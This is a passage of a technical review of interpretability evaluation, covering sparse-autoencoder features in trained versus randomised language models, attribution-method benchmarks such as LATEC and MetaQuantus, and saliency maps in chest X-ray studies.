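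A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a layer of the model produces a vector x of n activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that the model represents more than n concepts, each as a direction in the n-dimensional space, which can work if only a few concepts are present at once. The autoencoder tries to recover these directions in two steps:

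z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first step, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. The second, the decoder, multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction (a column of W₂) and adds up the results to approximate x. Training adjusts both steps to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. Suppose x is (1,1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.71,0.71). The first two directions can reproduce x with activations of 1 each, which add up to 2. The third can reproduce it alone with an activation of 1.41, so its penalty is smaller.

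Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 160 and 73,728 features, the Gini index of z is about 0.998 or higher for any text and any model, so the sparseness of z provides no information about the model.

### Randomising the language model

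An autoencoder has too many features for people to describe by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a feature is highly active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model given only this description then predicts where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared these scores for trained and random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on five versions of each model.

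| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Fully randomised | random numbers with the same mean and variance replace each weight matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | as above, but the vectors that stand for the tokens stay as trained |
| Initial | the weights are those from before training |
| Noise control | the weights are trained, but each token becomes a new random vector every time it occurs |

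For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. In the smallest models, the randomised versions had lower interpretability scores, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The scores did not reflect autoencoder quality very well either. On the billion-parameter model, autoencoders with a much smaller dictionary and a budget of only 4 reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores.

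### Why a random network has readable features

Most of the example features from the randomised models respond to a single token. One is active on "small", another on "tasks". Such features can exist without any learning, because language is already sparse: most words are absent from most sentences. If a layer's input is x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries and the columns of D are feature directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

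Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an autoencoder could recover the same features from the output. Real networks also contain ReLUs or similar functions. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random layers may even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether this effect or the preservation of z matters more in language models.

A feature that is active on "tasks" in a random network does respond to that word, so its description is correct and its high score is not exactly a mistake. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that training created the feature. Yona and Greenfeld argue similarly that, for digit images, maps of trained and random networks can look alike because both networks respond to the same input. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that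 other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the scoring procedure partly explained it.

Heap and colleagues also compare average scores, whereas Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves. Two autoencoders can have the same average score but entirely different features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares features from the trained and randomised versions of the smallest Pythia model and reports very low similarity in how the features relate to one another. The features therefore depend on the weights, even where the average score does not.

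### Measures that separate trained from random models

A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, so Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over tokens, using entropy, which is 0 if a feature responds to a single token. In trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise.

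The noise control also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Its features responded to many unrelated tokens, and nobody could describe them. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high interpretability score. This combination is better evidence of learning than the score alone, though Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and do not treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

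In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked at the connections between features instead. They trained one autoencoder on the input of a processing block of the language model and another on its output, then calculated how much a small change in each active input feature would change each active output feature. With 32 active features on each side, there are 1,024 derivatives. The limit on active features does not force any of these derivatives to be small, so their sparseness can provide information about the model.

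Far fewer of the derivatives were large in trained Pythia models than in randomised ones. This was true of ordinary autoencoders, and the difference was greater when Farnik and colleagues added a penalty on the derivatives during training. The penalty barely changed the interpretability scores. The method currently covers only one block at a time. An independent replication would be useful, because three of the method's four inventors also worked on the study by Heap and colleagues.

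Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that processes proteins as sequences of amino acids, and compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database that marks binding sites and other functional regions. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation. After they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched, but hundreds still each responded to a single type of amino acid. These are the protein equivalent of single-word features, so the result supports the same explanation as the Pythia experiment.

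A feature's match with outside labels does not show which model learned it. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins. In that model, 13.7 per cent of the features matched Swiss-Prot annotations, against 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. But the share was 21.3 per cent for the representation that the model receives as input from another protein model, ESM-C. Many of the matching features may therefore have come from ESM-C.

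Earlier experiments on one-layer transformers and chess-playing models had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts need not be sparse in the input. A rare word often has its own meaning, whereas a knight fork is a relation between pieces that a network has to compute.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

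If a sparse autoencoder does better on a trained network than on a random one, that would not show that its features are the only correct ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found responses to social situations in a dead salmon. It recommends random networks as a routine comparison, but argues that the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well.

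Sparse autoencoders trained with the same language model, data and settings can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of features from one such training run had a close, unique match in another. Features that are active often match more closely across runs. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.964 for the most frequent ones and 0.514 for the rarest, where 1 means the same direction.

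Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore kept the language model as trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They worked with layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can change only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
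- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each feature responds to, and only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for the middle layer of Gemma, with an average of 160 active features per token. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, where 1 is perfect. Probing measures how well the one or five most suitable features predict a concept such as a person's profession or the language of a text, where chance is 0.5. Editing swaps feature activations between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The editing score averages how well the swap changes the intended fact (the country) and how well it preserves other facts (the language people speak).

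| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current metrics are not enough to show that features are meaningful. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a judgement on sparse autoencoders.

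"Match" is too strong, because it compares the trained autoencoder with the best baseline on each task. Across all the layers tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing results for the other two layers are also less informative than they look, because an edit that changes nothing would preserve every other fact and score about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen autoencoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained one, so the test could hardly separate good features from useless ones there.

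The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction orthogonal to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.69, but single-feature probing only fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so the freedom to move away from the starting point does not fully explain the baselines' scores.

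More importantly, interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder is still trained in both decoder baselines, so their interpretable features may well reflect something it learned. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. The interpretability score is therefore better at detecting a random encoder than at detecting random decoder directions.

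The clearest evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the true features comes from artificial data with 3,200 known feature directions, of which about 20 are active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK type recovered 43 per cent, and when every feature was equally common it recovered almost all of them. This advantage did not hold in Gemma, where frozen versions of the TopK autoencoder again did nearly as well as the trained one.

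### The active budget

Rare features are also less reliable when the wording of a text changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They call this sensitivity, but it is a form of robustness. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, with three dictionary sizes and three budgets. The table shows averages over the dictionary sizes for rare features, which are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs. A near-tie means that the last feature included in the budget and the first one excluded differ by less than 0.01.

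| Active budget k | Rare features that stay active | Inputs with a near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

A larger budget improved reconstruction but made the representation less sparse and, for rare features, less robust. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to competition at the cutoff. In one example, a feature took the last of 128 places by a margin of 0.022. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning, it fell to rank 155 and became inactive. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94 per cent of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1 per cent of the time.

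The largest dictionary may be an exception to the averages. In the main experiment, 58.5 per cent of rare features stayed active with that dictionary and a budget of 128. Its average over all three budgets was 57.0 per cent, so the share cannot have been much higher with the smaller budgets. The two figures come from different numbers of training runs, but they suggest that most of the decline occurred in the smaller dictionaries.

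Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty for features that are active on a text but would be displaced by other features on its paraphrase. On new texts, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The gain was small on the language model Qwen, from 92.9 to 94.6 per cent, and on Gemma the share fell slightly, from 64.7 to 63.9 per cent.

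However, a feature should not always stay active when a text is paraphrased. A feature for the word "tasks" should switch off when the paraphrase uses "jobs", and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may track wording. Training an autoencoder to keep such a feature active would make the feature more robust but its description less accurate.

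## Benchmarks that score many methods on several properties

An explanation method that does better on one property often does worse on another, similar to the trade-off in sparse autoencoders between robust features and accurately described ones. An overall ranking of methods therefore depends on how much weight each property gets. The three maps of the six-pixel model are small enough to show this by hand.

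| Property | Test | Map A | Map B | Map C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | conditions met by Integrated Gradients | meets all | breaks linearity | breaks completeness | A |
| Sparseness | Gini index (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | B |
| Localisation | relevance mass accuracy (higher is better) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B and C |
| Parameter randomisation | correlation between old and new map (lower is better) | 0.03 | −0.20 | 1.00 | B |
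| Faithfulness | correlation with the fall in output when one pixel is removed (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 | A |

One can compare the maps overall by ranking them on each property, giving tied maps the average of their places, and averaging each map's ranks across the properties. The map with the lowest average rank is the overall winner.

| Weights | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
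| every property counts once | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| axioms and faithfulness count twice | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| only sparseness and localisation count | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With equal weights, map B scores highest, although it is unfaithful to the model. Map A scores higher only when axioms and faithfulness count double. The choice of tests also sets weights implicitly. A benchmark that measured sparseness by both the Gini index and entropy would count sparseness twice, and map B's lead over map A would grow from 0.4 to 0.7.

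### How LATEC ranks methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, one of the largest benchmarks of this kind. It covers images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. Each kind of data has three datasets and three networks. Two of the networks are convolutional and one is a transformer, which uses attention weights to combine information from different parts of the input.

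The benchmark includes 17 explanation methods, three of which use attention weights and so work only on transformers. It has 20 measures: 11 of faithfulness, 6 of robustness and 3 of complexity. Excluding combinations that do not apply, such as Grad-CAM on point clouds, leaves 7,560 combinations of data, network, method and measure. Klein and colleagues scored each one on 50 inputs.

The raw scores have different units and some have no upper limit, so averaging them directly would make little sense. Klein and colleagues instead proceed as follows:

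1. For each measure, standardise the scores and take a method's median score on every pairing of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods by the result, which gives one ranking per measure.
3. For each method, report the average of its ranks within faithfulness, robustness and complexity, together with their standard deviation, which shows how much the measures disagree.

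They also test whether the measures agree more than chance would predict. Random ranks among 17 methods would have a standard deviation of 4.9. They use Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether a method's actual ranks vary significantly less than that. On images, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases about Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. The measures agreed in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a method related to Grad-CAM).

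Some of the disagreement arises because the measures alter images in different ways. Occlusion ranks 3rd on images by region perturbation, which replaces patches much as occlusion does, but 15th and 16th by two measures that remove a few pixels at a time. Guided backpropagation ranks 2nd by one of those two, pixel flipping, but last by ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy interpolated values so that the altered image looks less odd. A study that used only pixel flipping or only ROAD could therefore have called guided backpropagation one of the most faithful methods or the least faithful.

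Integrated Gradients has similarly split ranks for robustness, 1st by two measures and between 11th and 13th by the other four. The standard deviation of these ranks is 5.2, slightly more than random ranks would have.

### Expected Gradients and LRP

No method ranked high on every criterion. The table shows average ranks among the 17 methods on images, rounded to whole numbers, where 1 is best.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
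|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Gradient times input | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Gradient | 11 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14 | 15 | 14 |

LRP ranks first and Expected Gradients last on all three complexity measures. On faithfulness, LRP ranks between 11th and 16th by ten of the eleven measures and first by the other, sufficiency, which tests whether inputs with similar maps get the same predicted label. Klein and colleagues concede that sufficiency works badly on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 or 100 photographs rarely contains several with the same label when there are 1,000 labels.

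Klein and colleagues explain LRP's results by its tendency to give scores to very few pixels. Such a map gets good scores on the complexity measures because it is simple, but it leaves out pixels that matter, which makes it less faithful. It also changes quickly when the image changes, which makes it less robust. This explanation fits the faithfulness ranks better than the robustness ranks. LRP tied with Expected Gradients and Grad-CAM for the best robustness on the two convolutional image networks, but came 14th of the 17 methods on the transformer. The transformer required a different propagation rule, so the rule or the architecture probably accounts for much of the low overall rank.

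They recommend Expected Gradients as an initial choice because it "consistently" ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. That claim is too strong for point clouds, where the method's average faithfulness rank is 8.0 out of 14. On the two convolutional point-cloud networks, it ranked last of 11 for faithfulness and 10th for robustness.

Expected Gradients' lead in robustness on images also comes partly from how the measures are weighted. Three of the six robustness measures belong to one family, which therefore determines half of the average rank. They compare the change in the map with the change in the input, the network's internal values or its output. Expected Gradients ranks 1st on all three, and 6th, 7th and 9th on the others. If the family counted as a single measure, the method's average rank would worsen from 4.2 to 5.8. It would still lead, but guided backpropagation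 would be close behind at 6.3.

The low ranks of Kernel SHAP and LIME on images are weak evidence against those methods. LATEC divided each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, or 196 patches for a standard ImageNet photograph, but fitted the two methods' linear models to only 10 altered copies of the image, which is too few to determine 196 separate effects. On point clouds, LIME scored 1,024 points from 10 copies and yet had the best average faithfulness rank, 5.2 out of 14. That result is hard to believe and casts some doubt on what the faithfulness measures detect in point clouds.

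### Why compact regions count as complex

Klein and colleagues advise caution with the complexity ranks. Grad-CAM has an average complexity rank of 12 on images, although its maps look less noisy than most. The three complexity measures (the Gini index, entropy and the number of scores above a threshold) all treat each pixel separately.

Suppose Grad-CAM marks a single cell of a 7 × 7 grid. Enlarging the grid to 224 × 224 pixels without smoothing turns that cell into a block of 1,024 pixels with equal scores. The table compares the resulting map with two scattered maps.

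| Map | Pixels counted | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| one block of 1,024 pixels | 1,024 | 6.9 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 scattered pixels | 1,024 | 6.9 | 0.98 |
| 20 scattered pixels | 20 | 3.0 | 0.9996 |

By every measure, the block is exactly as complex as 1,024 specks and more complex than 20 specks. Most people would find the block easiest to describe, since it marks one place in the picture. Klein and colleagues point out that the measures were first demonstrated on small images, such as handwritten digits, where single pixels matter more. They recommend developing new measures or asking users directly.

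The complexity measures rarely disagree with one another because none of them takes position into account. In LATEC's scheme, such agreement would normally make a ranking more trustworthy, but Levene's test cannot distinguish it from agreement between measures that capture a property correctly.

LATEC leaves out localisation because it requires annotated boxes, and it leaves out the axioms because they do not apply to every method. None of its 20 measures randomises the network's parameters either. It therefore covers only two of the requirements that conflict in the six-pixel example, sparseness and faithfulness.

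### Opposite results for LRP

Several LRP variants beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test of Binder and colleagues, but LRP ranks below all three on images in LATEC. Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results.

One difference is that Binder and colleagues used only convolutional networks, while a third of LATEC's image results come from a transformer, where LRP tied for last place on faithfulness. The transformer worsened LRP's rank but did not cause the disagreement, because on LATEC's two convolutional image networks LRP still tied with the plain gradient for 11th place among 14 methods, while Integrated Gradients was 6th.

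The experimenters also removed parts of the image in different ways. Binder and colleagues put blurred patches, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, over the regions with the highest average scores. Averaging should help a sparse map, because a few high scores are enough to mark a whole region. When a test removes single pixels, a map with many scores near zero barely indicates what to remove after the first few steps. Most of LATEC's tests remove single pixels, and many fill the gaps with black or random values.

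This does not seem to be the whole answer either. LATEC's region perturbation measure also removes patches (14 pixels wide on ImageNet), and LRP ranks 15th on it. LATEC's insertion test starts from a blurred image, and LRP ranks 14th on that. No LATEC measure combines patches with blurring, so the combination may still matter.

The remaining possible explanation is LRP itself, since the name covers a family of rules. For faithfulness, Binder and colleagues used a rule that adapts to each unit, passing back more negative score where the unit received more negative input. LATEC used fixed settings throughout its convolutional networks, then discarded negative scores for every method so that maps from Grad-CAM and its relatives would be comparable. It also chose each method's settings by looking at maps for five inputs per dataset. Scoring both sets of LRP maps with both kinds of test would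 settle the question, and LATEC's maps are public. Until someone does this, neither study supports a general statement about how faithful LRP is.

### Testing the measures themselves

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) examine how to tell a good measure from a bad one. Without a correct map, nobody can check directly whether a faithfulness measure captures faithfulness. Their software, MetaQuantus, instead changes either the image or the network's weights and checks whether the measure behaves consistently.

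A minor change leaves the prediction the same. For images, it adds noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, and for weights, it multiplies each one by a random number very close to 1. A disruptive change uses much more noise and alters the prediction. A good measure should hardly react to a minor change, but it should give worse scores after a disruptive one. MetaQuantus averages four quantities:

- the p-value of a test that compares the scores before and after a minor change, where a high p-value means that the scores are similar;
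- the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after a minor change;
- 1 minus the p-value after a disruptive change;
- the share of cases in which a disruptive change makes the score worse.

The maximum is 1, but a good measure will usually score lower. If a minor change has no systematic effect on the scores, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is near 0.5. The overall score then cannot be much above 0.875. Most measures in the ImageNet experiment had an average p-value close to 0.5 after minor changes.

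The table shows ImageNet results for seven of the ten measures tested. The overall score averages the experiments on images and on weights.

| Measure | Overall score | Ranks kept after a minor change to the image | Worse after disrupting the image | Worse after disrupting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 90% | 20% | 3% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.58 | 75% | 57% | 36% |
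| Gini index | 0.64 | 87% | 65% | 40% |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Parameter randomisation test | 0.70 | 97% | 72% | 54% |
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 71% | 57% | 86% |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 34% | 47% | 55% |

The localisation measures reacted weakly to disruption, which surprised Hedström and colleagues because noise usually scatters the scores over the image. They suggest that the marked regions are so large that even a scattered map falls mostly inside them. The measures reacted more strongly on a dataset with smaller regions, which supports this explanation. The pointing game is also less sensitive because it records only a hit or a miss. A map that already misses the object cannot score lower, and one that still hits it after the disruption keeps the same score.

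Complexity measures had the lowest overall scores across the four datasets in the study. Entropy ranked the methods in exactly the same order after minor changes to the image, but disruption seldom made its scores worse. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because a sparse map need not become more diffuse when the image turns to noise or the network stops working. MetaQuantus assumes that an explanation of a disrupted model should score worse, which suits faithfulness better than complexity.

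The randomisation and robustness measures did best in MetaQuantus. Hedström and colleagues suggest that these measures may be steadier because they already contain random sampling. Binder and colleagues object that pure noise gets an excellent result in the parameter randomisation test. High consistency does not rule out this weakness, because MetaQuantus changes images and weights but never replaces the explanation method with a random number generator.

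Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels and correlates their total score with the fall in output. In the ImageNet experiment, which compared only three explanation methods, almost invisible noise left methods in their old places 34 per cent of the time, about as often as a random reshuffle would. Averaging over many images may still give a stable ranking, but the ranking for a single image means very little. Hedström and colleagues nevertheless advise against dropping faithfulness in favour of steadier measures, because a complexity score contains less information about how the explanation relates to the model.

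### Combining properties without fixed weights

Bhatt and colleagues wanted explanations to be faithful, simple and stable under small changes to the input. They devised separate procedures for lowering an explanation's complexity and its sensitivity to the input. They left to future work whether a single procedure could reduce both at once.

One can compare methods without choosing weights by discarding any method that another equals or beats on every criterion. In the six-pixel example, map B is at least as good as map C on all five tests and better on three, so map C is discarded under any weighting. Maps A and B both remain because each scores better than the other on at least one test.

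This rule removes two of the eight methods in the table of LATEC's image results, occlusion and Kernel SHAP, because DeepSHAP beats both on all three averages. The more criteria a benchmark includes, the fewer methods the rule can remove, and users still have to decide which losses are acceptable. A lender who must name three reasons for refusing a loan might accept less faithfulness in return for a short list, while an engineer looking for a spurious correlation has little reason to accept that trade-off.

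*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) examines methods that optimise the map for the test by ranking features to maximise the insertion score minus the deletion score. Maximising this difference guarantees little beyond a good score on the same test, so the study also measures complexity, robustness, running time and sensitivity to noise in the network's layers, and repeats the faithfulness test with different replacements for the removed pixels.

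*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes such optimisation as one of several ways to manipulate an evaluation, since a map can score well on a metric without reflecting how the model decides. Another is adjusting the metric's settings. LATEC's designers adjusted settings where a measure could barely distinguish between the methods, but they finalised them before calculating any ranks.

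### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

No published benchmark appears to score the same methods on localisation, sparseness, parameter randomisation and the axioms. Several recent studies cover two or three of the four. The table compares them with LATEC and MetaQuantus.

| Study | Localisation | Sparseness | Parameter randomisation | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATEC | – | yes | – | – |
| MetaQuantus | yes | yes | yes | – |
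| *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* | – | yes | yes | – |
| Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues | yes | – | yes | – |

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added randomisation to their tests of localisation and faithfulness because a method can do well on both and still be largely independent of the model it is supposed to explain.

One reason for the gaps is that some tests need much more computing than others. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* therefore tested faithfulness on 1,000 images, but robustness and randomisation on only 100. Explanations are even harder to evaluate for models that combine text, images or sound. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for such models, found no study that used randomisation or axiomatic measures. According to the review, this is partly because it is hard to decide what to randomise and how to compare explanations across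 kinds of data. Most axioms also assume a single kind of input.

Measures can also favour one family of methods over another. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, judge that no single metric is neutral. They test class activation maps by deleting whole regions, because removing single pixels does not suit such coarse maps. This makes the test fairer to these maps, but the results cannot be compared with pixel-level results for other methods.

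Axioms are also awkward to include, because a proof covers every model in a class, while the other columns would hold averages over particular networks and images. Sarpong and Commey list the axioms that each method satisfies and discuss the published randomisation results separately. Adding localisation and sparseness figures from other studies to such a table might be misleading, because studies can test different variants of the same method. LRP localised best in CLEVR-XAI with the positive-only rule, but LATEC's sparseness ranks combine that rule on transformers with other rules on convolutional networks. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a further variant, SplitLRP, by randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was about 1.00, so the pixel ranking hardly depended on the layers that distinguish between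 classes.

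## Case studies in medical imaging and climate science

Researchers in medicine and climate science have used many of the same tests to choose an explanation method for a particular task. Their studies include comparisons that general benchmarks lack, such as with how accurately radiologists mark the same X-rays. These researchers also have a reason to weight some properties more than others, because they know what they need the explanation maps for.

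### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Medical studies often use attribution maps to show where a disease is, although the inventors of these methods meant them to explain predictions. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested how well this works. They used 10,675 X-rays from a dataset on pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 from a dataset on pneumonia. The first dataset has exact masks of the affected area and the second has boxes. They trained two convolutional networks, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect each disease, and applied four tests:

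- Localisation: the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked pixel scores higher than every unmarked one. To pass, a method must beat the average of the masks or boxes in the training and validation data, which is the same picture for every patient.
- Parameter randomisation: after cascading randomisation of the whole network, the new map must resemble the old one less than the maps of randomly paired X-rays resemble each other.
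- Repeatability: maps from two training runs of Inception v3 must have a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.5.
- Reproducibility: the same, but for maps from Inception v3 and DenseNet-121.

The table shows the datasets on which each method passed.

| Method | Localisation | Parameter randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | both | neither | both | pneumonia |
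| Guided Grad-CAM | neither | both | both | pneumonia |
| Grad-CAM | neither | both | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | neither | both | pneumonia | neither |
| Gradient | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| SmoothGrad | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| Integrated Gradients | neither | neither | neither | neither |

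XRAI divides the image into regions and adds them to the map in order of their Integrated Gradients scores. It scored 0.224 for localisation on pneumothorax and 0.519 on pneumonia, against 0.142 and 0.465 for the average mask. Its maps were also the most similar across training runs, but it failed the randomisation test because its maps still resembled the originals too closely after the network's parameters were randomised. Both the similarity across runs and the failed test are probably due to the region outlines coming from the image and not from the network. Someone who chose a method by localisation and repeatability alone would have picked XRAI without noticing that it failed the randomisation test.

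Guided backpropagation is the standard example of a method that fails the randomisation test, but it passed on both datasets. Arun and colleagues judged the maps only after randomising every layer, including the early layers, to which guided backpropagation does respond. Their threshold also differs between methods. Gradient maps of different patients probably have little in common, which would make the threshold for the gradient very low and could explain why the gradient failed on pneumothorax.

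They also found that SmoothGrad maps located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it was trained. For Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, the difference was not significant. This is stronger evidence against using these maps to find pneumonia than a low localisation score would be, because a random network has learned nothing about the disease.

Networks trained on the masks or boxes did better than any map, scoring 0.404 on pneumothorax and 0.596 on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend such networks for locating disease. That seems right, but the maps' lower scores do not show that they are unfaithful. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. Much of the tube may lie outside the mask, so a faithful map could score poorly. Low repeatability does not show that the maps are unfaithful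 either, because different models need not produce the same maps, as Arun and colleagues accept.

### Maps compared with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods with radiologists on the same localisation task. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on 668 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset, and three others then marked the same images independently. The researchers tested seven explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, with three networks. Of these combinations, Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally localised best.

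On average, Grad-CAM's intersection over union with the reference outlines was 24 per cent lower than that of the second group of radiologists. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline 29 per cent less often than the single point the radiologists chose. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent.

For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists'. By the single-point measure, however, Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the radiologists on any finding. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, and their best average overlap, for an enlarged heart, was only 0.72. A low overlap can therefore reflect disagreement about borders, and Saporta and colleagues advise reporting both measures.

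The network was very good at detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the device in 36 per cent of cases, compared with more than 90 per cent for the radiologists. Grad-CAM's low resolution may be part of the reason. Each cell of its 14 × 14 grid was about 140 pixels wide on a typical X-ray, so the peak can miss a thin tube. Across all findings, localisation was worse for small, elongated or irregular shapes and better when the network was more confident. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the explanation method caused the poor results.

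Zhang, Chao and colleagues later tested the link between map and prediction more directly. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, they altered chest X-rays in a way that lowered a commercial prototype's performance by 8.6 per cent without affecting its maps. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 45 per cent of the time. A doctor looking at the map would have had no warning that the prediction had become less reliable.

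Three-dimensional scans seem harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

Good localisation may not be enough for users. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) reports that surgeons found attribution maps the least satisfying of several kinds of explanation. One surgeon objected that the maps concentrated on the most obvious anatomical boundaries rather than the neighbouring areas, which are the most dangerous in an operation. Others wanted to know how confident the system was, which an attribution map does not show.

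### Classifying brain tumours without seeing them

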